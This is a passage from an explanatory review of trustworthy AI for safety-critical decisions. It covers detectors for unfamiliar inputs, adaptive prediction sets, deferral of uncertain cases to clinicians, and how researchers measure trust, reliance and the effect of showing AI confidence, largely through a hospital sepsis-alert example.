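Kshirsagar argues in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* that confident wrong answers are more dangerous than no answer, so a system needs a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Detectors do this by comparing each new case with the training data. Ordinary statistics are enough when each case has only a few measurements. They can flag a patient with a pulse of 150 and a weight of 80 kilograms as unusual, even though that pulse is normal for a newborn and that weight is normal for an adult. For images, a neural network can reduce each picture to a list of numbers, and the detector then measures how far the new picture's list is from those of the training pictures.

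A detector for unfamiliar inputs can only check the data the system records. If the sepsis program has no field for a recent birth, a new mother's readings look like those of many septic patients, so the detector doesn't flag her case as unfamiliar. It may also flag an odd but harmless input, such as a scan with a hospital logo in the corner.

Other checks look at many cases together, and each has its own gap.

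| What the hospital compares | What this can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each case with the training data | Strange readings, damaged images | Familiar readings that now mean something else |
| This fortnight's inputs with earlier ones | A change in patients or tests | Whether the change makes the advice worse |
| This week's number of alerts with last week's | A sudden rise, within days | Whether the extra alerts are right |
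| Stated probabilities with confirmed diagnoses | Lost calibration | Errors in the diagnoses, and any problem too recent to have outcomes |

Only the comparison with diagnoses measures accuracy directly, but the program can influence the diagnoses. The sepsis definition in the 2026 study of four health systems requires that someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as septic and the alert as correct. An alert can also look like a false alarm if it leads to early treatment that stops sepsis from developing. Wong and colleagues say this problem has no standard solution. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance. Running a program silently, as the Boston hospitals did, avoids the problem only until clinicians start to see the alerts.

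### Prediction sets that adapt

Developers can also adjust prediction sets as conditions change. Hullman and colleagues describe two families of methods.

Weighting methods let some calibration cases count for more than others. If new mothers are 1% of the calibration patients but 10% of the patients on a new ward, each new mother in the calibration set counts about ten times as much when the developer sets the threshold. The developer needs to know how the mix of patients has changed, and the method assumes that the same readings still point to the same diagnoses. It can't help if the calibration cases included no new mothers.

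Online methods move the threshold after every outcome. In a version that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, the program keeps a working error rate *α*ₜ and updates it after each patient:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where *α* is again the target error rate, *γ* sets the size of the steps, and errₜ is 1 if the last set omitted the true diagnosis and 0 if it didn't. With *α* at 10% and *γ* at 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets longer. Each success raises it by 0.1 points, so nine successes cancel one miss.

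This works however the patients change. Starting from 10%, twelve misses in a row would push the working rate below zero, and the set would then contain every diagnosis and could not miss. The total number of misses can therefore never exceed one in ten patients by more than about 11. That excess is negligible over 10,000 patients, but it still allows a dozen consecutive misses in the first week of an epidemic. The method also needs the true diagnosis of every patient soon afterwards, including those the doctor sent home, and it still guarantees only an average miss rate.

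### How many cases prove that failures are rare?

All of these methods learn from failures, and the most dangerous failures may be too rare to learn from. A clean record proves less than people tend to think. If a system fails with probability *p* in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

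(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free cases needed | Time at 50 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | 6 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 2 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 20 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 | 164 years |

A single failure along the way raises the 30,000 to about 47,000.

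Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards *n*. A program can miss sepsis only in someone who has it, so *n* in the study of version 2 is the 7,401 visits with sepsis, not all 227,091 visits. Even if a program had caught all 7,401, we could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 2,500 cases of sepsis.

The cases also have to be independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Thirty thousand drives in clear weather provide almost no evidence about how the system performs in fog, and a software update can make the old record irrelevant. Someone must also notice and record the failures. If only half of them are recorded, then after *n* cases with no recorded failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 6/*n*, not 3/*n*.

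### Giving no advice below a threshold

Nobody can collect 30,000 cases of every unusual condition, so a developer may prefer that the system give no advice where there is little evidence. This is called abstention, or deferral if the system also passes the case to a person. In many designs, the AI decides the remaining cases alone, which goes beyond decision support.

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as handing a person every case in which the model's confidence is below 80%. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate on the cases the model keeps, but the model keeps fewer cases. The table shows made-up results for a model and a doctor who each assessed the same 1,000 cases.

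| Model's confidence | Cases | Model's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 400 | 8 | 20 |
| 80–95% | 300 | 36 | 45 |
| 60–80% | 200 | 60 | 40 |
| Below 60% | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 154 | 165 |

With a threshold of 95%, the model keeps 400 cases, gets 2% of them wrong, and passes the rest to a doctor. With a threshold of 80%, it keeps 700 and gets 6.3% wrong. The stricter threshold gives the model a lower error rate, but the doctor also makes mistakes on the cases she receives, and both kinds of error affect patients. The 80% threshold leads to the fewest total errors, with 144, compared with 153 at 95% and 164 at 60%.

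The doctor beats the model only in the 60–80% row, so the best division of the work is to pass on just those 200 cases. This gives 134 errors, fewer than any of the options above. The model is no better than a coin toss on cases below 60%, but the doctor does even worse, so those cases are better left with the model. Kshirsagar states that human judgement consistently outperforms AI where the stakes of an error are highest, at the extremes of the model's confidence. That may be true of many tasks, but a hospital would have to check it for its own doctors before setting a threshold.

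### Learning to defer

A system that learns to defer takes the person's errors into account from the start. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains one system both to predict and to decide which cases to pass on. The quantity to minimise is the error of the pair:

P(case kept and model wrong) + P(case passed on and expert wrong).

The best rule is to pass a case to the expert when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. Computers cannot efficiently minimise this sum directly, so the paper provides a smoother substitute that leads to the same rule if there is enough data. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, add that the model should be trained to cover the expert's weaknesses. In the table above, improving the model only in the 60–80% row would help less than an equal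 improvement in the other rows, because the doctor can already handle most cases in that row.

A 2023 study applied the idea to medical images with a system called CoDoC (Complementarity Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). CoDoC works alongside the hospital's diagnostic AI, using that AI's confidence score to either accept its reading or send the image to a clinician. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey, reports that on breast cancer and tuberculosis, CoDoC produced fewer false alarms than clinicians reading alone or in pairs, and required fewer human readings. Those tests used stored images that clinicians had already read in the ordinary way, so they could not show how clinicians would read a case they knew the software had referred to them. Published prospective tests of CoDoC are hard to find.

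*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) also used past records, to test an algorithm that could choose an antibiotic or defer to the doctor. Deferring earned the reward for the drug the doctor had prescribed, plus a small bonus. This favored deferring when the doctor had chosen well and deciding when the doctor was likely to be wrong. Once the algorithm deferred more than 40% of cases, the gap between its choices and the doctors' on the remaining cases grew, both in how often the drug was unsuitable and in how often it was one that doctors try to hold in reserve.

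A deferral rule requires data on how the model and the expert perform on the same cases. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) describes a system for classifying medical texts that passes difficult ones from a small specialised language model to a larger general one. In one task, passing on 16.8% of cases raised the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, from 0.887 to 0.980. According to the paper, the rule needs cases on which both models have been tested, which a new task lacks, and it goes out of date when either model improves. Getting such data from doctors is much more expensive, and their error rates change as staff leave, gain experience or get tired, so a deferral rule is vulnerable to distribution shift in the doctors as well as in the patients.

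### What deferral does to the operator's work

Deferral changes which cases people handle. In the table, the doctor gets 16.5% of all 1,000 cases wrong. If she receives only the 300 below 80% confidence, she gets a third of them wrong, and a manager who compares the two figures may think she has become careless. She now handles only the cases the system leaves to her, a problem Bainbridge warned about, and has fewer easy cases to keep her in practice. Her error rates may then rise further, but the developer calculated the threshold from the old rates.

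Operators may also misread the absence of advice. Epic's second version withholds its score in the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count, because it cannot produce a reliable one. Across the four health systems, between 10% and 30% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. A doctor who sees no alert for such a patient may think the program found little risk, when it had made no usable estimate. Developers sometimes withhold predictions for groups of patients on which a model does badly, and those patients' doctors could draw the same wrong conclusion.

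One remedy is a message that says "no estimate" and gives the reason. A doctor who sees it can infer that the case is probably hard, which may lead her to order a useful test or to abandon a correct first impression. A design by Strong and colleagues, which the survey *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* describes, uses a language model to pass on uncertain cases with a short text listing the main reasons for and against the diagnosis. The doctor can weigh these reasons, but she has more to read, and the survey notes that clinicians in fast-paced settings are already overloaded and often reluctant to spend time on an AI system.

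Deferring cases to people can add to their workload when they have the least time. If an epidemic brings in patients unlike those in the training data, a system that defers uncertain cases will send more of them to doctors who are already busy. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) builds limits on each expert's workload into the deferral rule. These limits protect staff, but once staff reach them, the system has to decide cases it would otherwise have deferred or leave those cases waiting.

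The person also needs enough time to take over. The emergency doctor has a few minutes, but a driver whose car warns of fog just before a collision can no longer do anything useful. If the system cannot hand over early enough, the designer needs a fallback that does not depend on the person, such as slowing the car as soon as visibility begins to drop.

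## How are trust and reliance measured?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. They ask people about it in questionnaires, or they record whether people follow the AI's advice, which measures reliance. The two methods can give different results, and each has technical problems.

### The standard trust questionnaire

The most widely used trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. If so, a researcher can reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 ratings into a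 single trust score.

Jian and colleagues built their trust scale from groups of words that people link with trust in machines. Expert reviewers for a database of human-robot interaction scales at George Mason University note that the original paper does not report how the team turned these words into statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 may therefore partly reflect the questionnaire rather than the system.

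McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, checked whether the scale works for modern AI. They gave 540 people in the United States a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an app that diagnoses illness. Some descriptions showed the system performing well or treating its users fairly, and others showed the opposite. Trust scores were higher for the better system in every comparison, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. Trust scores, age, gender, education, general readiness to trust and the description people had read together explained more than 70% of the variation in how strongly they intended to use the system, with trust scores contributing the most.

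These results are weaker support than they look, because people read about a system but never used it. One of the intention statements, "I would follow the system's recommendation", is also close in meaning to the trust statements. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions, and call for tests against actual behaviour. The descriptions also differed greatly. A scale that separates a good system from a bad one might still miss a fall in accuracy from 95% to 70%, which a doctor would need to notice after a software update.

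Answering a twelve-question scale interrupts work, so researchers usually give it only at the end of a task. McGrath and colleagues therefore made a short form with three statements, about the person's confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability and its trustworthiness. In two more studies, with 362 people, the short form predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. None of its statements mentions fairness, but scores still fell when the system described was unfair. A doctor could respond to the three statements several times in a shift, so researchers could track changes in her trust.

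### Are trust and distrust separate?

If all 12 statements measure one attitude, people's answers to them should rise and fall together. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Trust or Distrust AI* with 1,485 people, who each rated a self-driving car and a chatbot after watching them on video. Each person saw one behave well and the other badly. In the bad versions, the car approached a pedestrian at a crossing without seeming to slow down, and the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

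The answers did not fit a single dimension. An earlier version of the paper, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), reports a score of 0.157 on a standard measure of misfit, which should be below 0.06. When the researchers scored trust and distrust separately and dropped two statements that fitted badly, "I am wary of the AI" and "I am familiar with the AI", the misfit fell to 0.110. This is still too high, although two other measures of fit reached their targets. An eight-item scale that Hoffman and colleagues designed for AI in 2023 fitted a single trust dimension much better. The US Army Research Laboratory has also re-analysed trust data with separate trust and distrust scores.

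McGrath and colleagues found the same two groups of statements but are less sure what they mean. The groups may appear only because people respond differently to negatively worded statements, whatever the statements are about. Suppose one doctor averages 4.5 on the trust statements and 3.5 on the distrust statements, and another answers 7 to everything. Once the distrust answers are reversed, both score 4.5 overall. The second doctor may find the sepsis program dependable for most patients but dangerous for women who have just given birth, and so have good reason to both trust and distrust it. Or she may have ticked the last box on every line without reading. Separate trust and distrust scores would distinguish the two doctors, but would not show why the second answered 7 to everything.

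Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaire they adopt, often by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Even this small change can matter because the name of a technology affects how people judge it, yet researchers rarely retest a scale after altering it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which is about changes to Jian's scale, also warns that altering a validated survey can easily spoil it.

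McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 review that counted 30 trust scales and many single questions. It found that researchers most often write their own measure, in many cases just one question. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) describes a nine-item scale from defence research, for uses such as software that takes control of an aircraft to stop it hitting the ground. The scale covers how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs. With so many measures in use, if trust rises by 10% in one study and 5% in another, it is hard to tell which study changed trust more.

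### Eight combinations of decisions and advice

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often the operator's decision matches the advice. But a doctor who agrees with the software in 90 of 100 cases may have followed it, or she may have reached the same conclusions on her own. Researchers therefore often ask for a first decision, show the advice, and then ask for a final decision. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, compares the labels that different schools of research give these combinations.

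In the table below, a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about sepsis. At first, she and the software are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10, only the software is right in 20, and only the doctor is right in 10.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Cases | Traditional label | Label in the 2023 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | None |
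| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |

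The last column follows a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which uses two scores. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the operator switches to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she keeps her right answer, out of those where she was right at first and the advice was wrong. The doctor's scores are

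relative AI reliance = 14 ÷ (14 + 6) = 0.70,

relative self-reliance = 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.40.

Her final accuracy is 60 + 14 + 4 = 78%, which is higher than the 70% she would have scored alone but lower than the software's 80%. To beat the software with the same relative AI reliance, she would have to keep at least 7 of her 10 right answers instead of 4. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), reliance is appropriate under Schemmer's scheme only when the pair does better than either could alone, so this doctor's reliance would not qualify.

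Many studies report two cruder figures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice, here 90%. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the software's answer, here 20 out of 30, or 67%. Another doctor with the same two figures could have a final accuracy anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on in which 20 disagreements she switched.

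Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together. A doctor who switched to the software's answer at random in two thirds of disagreements would score about 0.67 on the first and 0.33 on the second. Random switching gives scores that add up to 1 on average, because switching more often raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount. The doctor in the earlier example has a total of 1.10, so she is only slightly better than chance at telling when the software is right.

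Even that slight advantage is uncertain. With four successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 17% to 69%. In an experiment with 20 decisions and the same proportions, only two cases would count towards her relative self-reliance, so it could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Averaging over hundreds of people gives a usable figure for the group, but a hospital would need a great many cases to judge one doctor this way.

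### What the scores leave out

Schemmer's scores ignore the 70 cases in which the doctor and the software agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that such cases do not clearly show reliance, because the person might have reached the same final decision without any advice. But excluding them can hide over-reliance. In 10 of them both were wrong, and seeing the software agree may have stopped the doctor from ordering a test that would have revealed her mistake. The traditional method counts those 10 cases as over-reliance, so under that method she accepted 16 of 20 wrong recommendations (80%). Among the disagreements alone, she accepted 6 of 10 (60%).

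A third school, which follows work by Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, measures how strongly the technology dominates a person's decisions, for better or worse. It expresses the effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a result under two conditions. Its labels can confuse readers who know the other schools, because it calls switching from a wrong answer to the software's right one "beneficial over-reliance", whereas most researchers use "over-reliance" only for accepting wrong advice.

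The traditional labels depend only on the advice and the final decision. The other two schools also need a first decision, made before seeing the advice, and asking for one may change the final decision. A doctor who has written down "influenza" may defend that answer, or may have thought about the patient more carefully than if the software's answer had already been on the screen. On a real ward, the alert often arrives before the doctor has formed a view, so the hospital's records contain no first decision to compare with the final one.

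### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

A doctor can lose accuracy by following an AI's recommendations too often, too rarely, or the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

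Suppose the 30 disagreements in the example fall into two groups that the doctor can tell apart. In 20 of them the patient is typical, and the software is right 16 times. In the other 10 the patient has just given birth, and the software is right only 4 times. An ideal decision-maker would follow the software for the typical patients and keep the doctor's first decision for the new mothers. That gives 16 + 6 = 22 right decisions. Adding the 60 cases in which both were right brings the total to 82 out of 100.

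For each doctor, the researcher also calculates the best result anyone could expect if they followed the software as often as she did. The gap between 82 and that figure is the loss from relying on the software too much or too little. The gap between that figure and her actual result is the loss from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it.

| Doctor | Disagreements in which she follows the software | Best expected result at that rate | Her actual result | Lost by relying too much or too little | Lost by choosing the wrong cases |
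|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 20 of 30 | 82 | 78 | 0 | 4 |
| One who always follows | 30 of 30 | 80 | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One who seldom follows | 10 of 30 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 4 |

The first doctor follows the software exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so her entire loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. She needs to learn that the software does badly on new mothers. If she can't learn this, she would do better following it every time. The third doctor loses more by following the software too rarely than by choosing the wrong cases, and might gain a lot just from seeing its record.

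The comparison also sets a realistic target. Perfect scores for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would mean 90 right decisions in 100, but the doctor could reach that only by knowing who was right in each disagreement. With the information she has, the best scores she can expect are 0.80 and 0.60, which would mean 82 right decisions, only 2 more than the software makes alone. We would therefore learn little about the doctors from an experiment that found no gain over the software in this setting.

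Because the method uses payoffs, it can also weight some errors more than others. If the six right recommendations that the first doctor rejected were warnings, she sent home six patients with sepsis. We assumed earlier that a missed case is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, so this adds up to 120 units of harm. If the six were all-clears, she treated six people who didn't need treatment, for 6 units of harm. Her relative AI reliance is 0.70 in both cases because it counts each rejected right recommendation equally.

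To use this method, the researcher has to know what information the doctor had and how often the software is right given that information. If the doctor can also see a rash that nobody recorded, the true ideal is higher than 82, and the calculation understates how far the doctor falls short of it. Guo, Wu and colleagues also assume that people can make their own prediction about every case and that they look at the recommendation before they decide, but a busy doctor may do neither.

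### Models that follow trust over time

A questionnaire at the end of a session measures trust only once, though it may have changed many times. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. The supervisor set how far the robots spread out. A wider formation searched faster, but its findings were less certain. People reported whenever their trust rose or fell, and each report moved their trust score by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If someone reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused until they did.

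The researchers then fitted a simple equation to the reports:

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *aT*ₜ + *bP*ₜ + *c*,

where *T* is trust and *P* is the robots' recent success in finding survivors compared with a longer-term average. The number *a* is the share of current trust that carries over to the next moment, *b* is the effect of performance, and *c* is a constant. The equation uses one set of numbers when recent performance is below average and another when it is at or above average, so trust can fall faster than it rises. Extra rules keep it between 0 and 100.

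People fell into three groups. About 59%, whom Williams and colleagues call ambivalent, carried over nearly the same share of their trust at each step whether performance was good or poor. About 33% were pessimists, who lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. They carried over 98.8% of their trust at each step when performance was poor and 99.7% when it was good. The remaining 8%, the optimists, showed the reverse pattern. The researchers fitted the equation to each person's first full session and tested it on the second. Using a separate equation for each group gave a smaller maximum error than using one equation for everybody. For the pessimists and optimists, the group equations also did better than equations fitted to individuals, probably because the individual equations had picked up quirks of the first session.

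There are reasons to be careful with these groups. There are only about four optimists, and the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51, however good the model is. In the pessimists' equation, performance has a negative effect on trust in both good and bad periods. Taken literally, this means that finding survivors faster than usual made these people trust the robots less, which suggests that the equation reflects something other than a response to performance.

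Williams and colleagues hope that a system could use such a model to estimate its supervisor's trust with few questions, and eventually steer that trust to a suitable level. Steering trust would also require a way to determine what level is suitable. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a prototype of such a system, a chatbot that keeps a running score from 0 to 1 for the user's trust and another for its own trustworthiness. If the trust score exceeds the trustworthiness score by more than a set margin, the chatbot warns the user to check its answers. If the trust score is too low, the chatbot offers reassurance. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps.

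In all 15 sessions, the chatbot classed the user as under-trusting before the user had typed a message. This was the result of subtracting a test result from a questionnaire rating. The chatbot's trustworthiness score started at 0.925 because the underlying language model had scored 92.5% on a general knowledge test. The users' trust scores came from a questionnaire in which they rated statements from 1 to 7, and averaged 0.658 after conversion to a 0–1 scale. That average is equivalent to about 5 out of 7, so these people were fairly willing to trust the chatbot.

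Later readings had similar problems. A hidden observer entered most of the evidence about the chatbot's trustworthiness by hand, including planted flaws, and unvalidated rules of thumb turned this evidence into a score. The designers set the narrowest margin for the legal tasks so that the system would react most readily there, but it reacted least often because the gaps in those sessions happened to be smaller. The starting questionnaire counted worry about privacy as a sign of trust because the researchers had not reversed the scoring of those items. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi report most of these faults themselves, and present the study as a test of the design that provides little evidence about users. They conclude that such a system should compare the evidence behind the two scores as well as the scores themselves.

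### When trust and reliance diverge

The evidence suggests that trust does not closely govern reliance, so a hospital could not survey its doctors' trust in an AI system and infer how much they rely on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of studies on risky decisions, found that when people report less trust in a system, their reliance on it does not consistently fall to match. It also found that few studies had measured what people do after they see a system fail, so the size of the mismatch is still uncertain.

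Trust can be higher or lower than reliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system greatly just because it agrees with them, and that they may have to rely on a system they don't trust. After a bad error, doctors could report much less trust in the sepsis program when surveyed but still accept its recommendations as before, perhaps because the ward was full. A manager who saw only the survey would think the doctors had become more careful.

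Some measures hide such a mismatch. The CRiDiT chatbot's trust score is based about 85% on whether the user accepted the last answer and about 15% on the user's ratings. The score therefore mostly measures reliance, and a user who accepted an answer while losing confidence in it would still appear to trust the chatbot. The score did not change after 16 of the 25 recorded drops in the chatbot's trustworthiness. Users may not have noticed the flaws, or they may have reacted in ways the score did not capture.

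### The state of the data

For their review, Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. Of 729 search results, 22 studies qualified. They excluded the others for reasons such as having no human participants or measuring only accuracy, agreement or switching. The 22 studies averaged about 309 participants, but 20 of them used novices, mainly members of the public or paid online workers. Nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and 7 used a simulated AI.

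A novice and a specialist can get the same score for relative self-reliance for different reasons. The specialist may keep her answer because she has noticed something the software missed, while the novice may keep hers because she has nothing else to go on. The novice also loses only a small bonus if she is wrong. The figures from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how doctors, pilots or controllers would score.

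The studies also measured different things:

| What the study measured | Studies, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 8 |

More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance. This is a problem when choosing between designs, because a warning that made people reject all advice would cut over-reliance to zero. The harm would show up only in studies that also counted how often people rejected correct advice.

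Researchers know more than the count of 22 suggests. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases using terms such as "appropriate reliance", and they acknowledge that they may have missed studies that call the same thing "appropriate trust". They could also have missed experiments with professionals that report "automation bias", for the same reason. Still, a hospital that wanted to compare its doctors' scores with published ones would find very few suitable figures.

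### Missing theory

Researchers can use trust questionnaires to compare two groups, or to see whether trust falls when a system gets worse, but not to tell whether someone trusts a system exactly the right amount. More data would not solve this, because no theory establishes what rating out of 7 would be correct for a program that is right 80% of the time. Lee and See's account of trust explains why an attitude might lead to reliance, but it does not predict how much reliance should follow from a given questionnaire score.

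Researchers also have no agreed way to adjust for the difficulty of the task or the skill of the person. Relative self-reliance, for example, gives the same credit for keeping a right answer against absurd advice as against plausible advice, which is harder to reject. Two experiments can therefore produce different scores only because the wrong advice was more obviously wrong in one of them. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of trust measures, suggests choosing the definition and the measure to suit the setting and how human-like the system is. That might make each study more accurate, but it would make studies even harder to compare.

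Most experiments treat reliance as fixed, though operators use the same system for months and change their habits as they learn its faults. Existing models of trust over time describe how a trust score changes during a session lasting minutes. They do not explain how a doctor learns that a program performs poorly for patients who have recently given birth, or how long she remembers it.

The widest gap in these measures concerns language models, whose advice can be partly right. Every measure of reliance described here assumes that advice is either right or wrong and that the operator either takes it or doesn't. A language model might give a doctor a paragraph with the right diagnosis, a dose that is too high and no mention of the patient's allergy. If she accepts the diagnosis, corrects the dose and overlooks the allergy, she has appropriately relied on one part of the advice, correctly rejected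 another and missed an omission, and none of the eight combinations describes that mix.

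## Does showing the AI's confidence improve decisions?

An operator who knows only that a system is right 80% of the time can't tell from that figure which recommendations to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter studied this problem in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Pilots flew a simulator with a neural network designed to detect in-flight icing and help them deal with it. Some pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while others saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time. According to a presentation from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, showing the system's changing confidence improved trust calibration.

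### Why better calibrated trust may not improve accuracy

People can rely on an AI more when it is more confident without making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. In each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence. The participants' own predictions were right 65% of the time and the AI's 75%.

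People who did not see the confidence score chose the AI's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the score chose the AI's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Yet the two groups' final decisions did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues think this happened because people and the AI tended to do poorly on the same cases. When the AI's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so they had little to gain by switching to its prediction. When its confidence was low, their own predictions were no better than the AI's.

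Two equally skilled doctors could therefore get very different results from the same confidence score. Suppose a program assesses 200 patients and reports high confidence in half of its answers. Without the program, each doctor would assess 140 of the patients correctly. Both decide to follow the program when its confidence is high and their own judgement when it is low.

| Who decides | Right in 100 high-confidence cases | Right in 100 low-confidence cases | Total right |
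|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| Doctor A alone | 85 | 55 | 140 |
| Doctor B alone | 65 | 75 | 140 |
| Doctor A with the program | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| Doctor B with the program | 95 | 75 | 170 |

Doctor A uses the confidence score as its designers intended but does worse than the program alone, because the cases that are hard for the program are also hard for her. Doctor B is good at those cases, so she can use the score to see when her own judgement is most useful.

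Zhang and colleagues tried to give half their participants an advantage of this kind. These participants knew that their AI lacked the most informative fact, whether the person was married. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the AI lost only one percentage point of accuracy without that fact. An emergency doctor who can examine the patient may have more to add than these participants did. The experiment was also small, with 36 people in each half, and could have missed a modest benefit. A similar test by Behzad and colleagues, with 272 people, found a small gain from confidence scores compared with working alone.

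### Fregosi and colleagues' logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a larger effect in a 2026 experiment, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

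The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated on 8 puzzles, where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. They called it miscalibrated on 7 others, where it was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. On the remaining 5, the AI had medium confidence.

| Measure | "Calibrated" puzzles | "Miscalibrated" puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
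| Tendency to give up a right answer for wrong advice (odds ratio) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Tendency to keep a wrong answer despite right advice (odds ratio) | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Appropriate reliance (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Usefulness of the advice, as rated by participants (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

These figures do not show how much a well-calibrated AI would help, because the study uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense. On the 8 calibrated puzzles, the confidence label correctly indicated whether the answer was right. A well-calibrated AI's confidence doesn't do this, since about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is wrong. Fregosi and colleagues would class each of those wrong answers as miscalibrated, but if all the answers were right, 90% would be too low.

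Every participant also used the same AI and saw both kinds of puzzle. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was right on 8, so over the whole session it was barely more informative than a coin toss. The experiment does show that people follow such labels. Participants did well where the label was right and gained almost nothing where it was wrong. Their ratings of usefulness also depended more on how confident the AI appeared (2.48 for high confidence, 1.87 for low) than on whether that confidence was justified.

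The size of the effect is uncertain too. Each puzzle had the same label for everyone, and everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, so some of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles themselves. Testing more people would not solve this, because the comparison would still be between 8 puzzles and 7 others.

### Do people notice when confidence is wrong?

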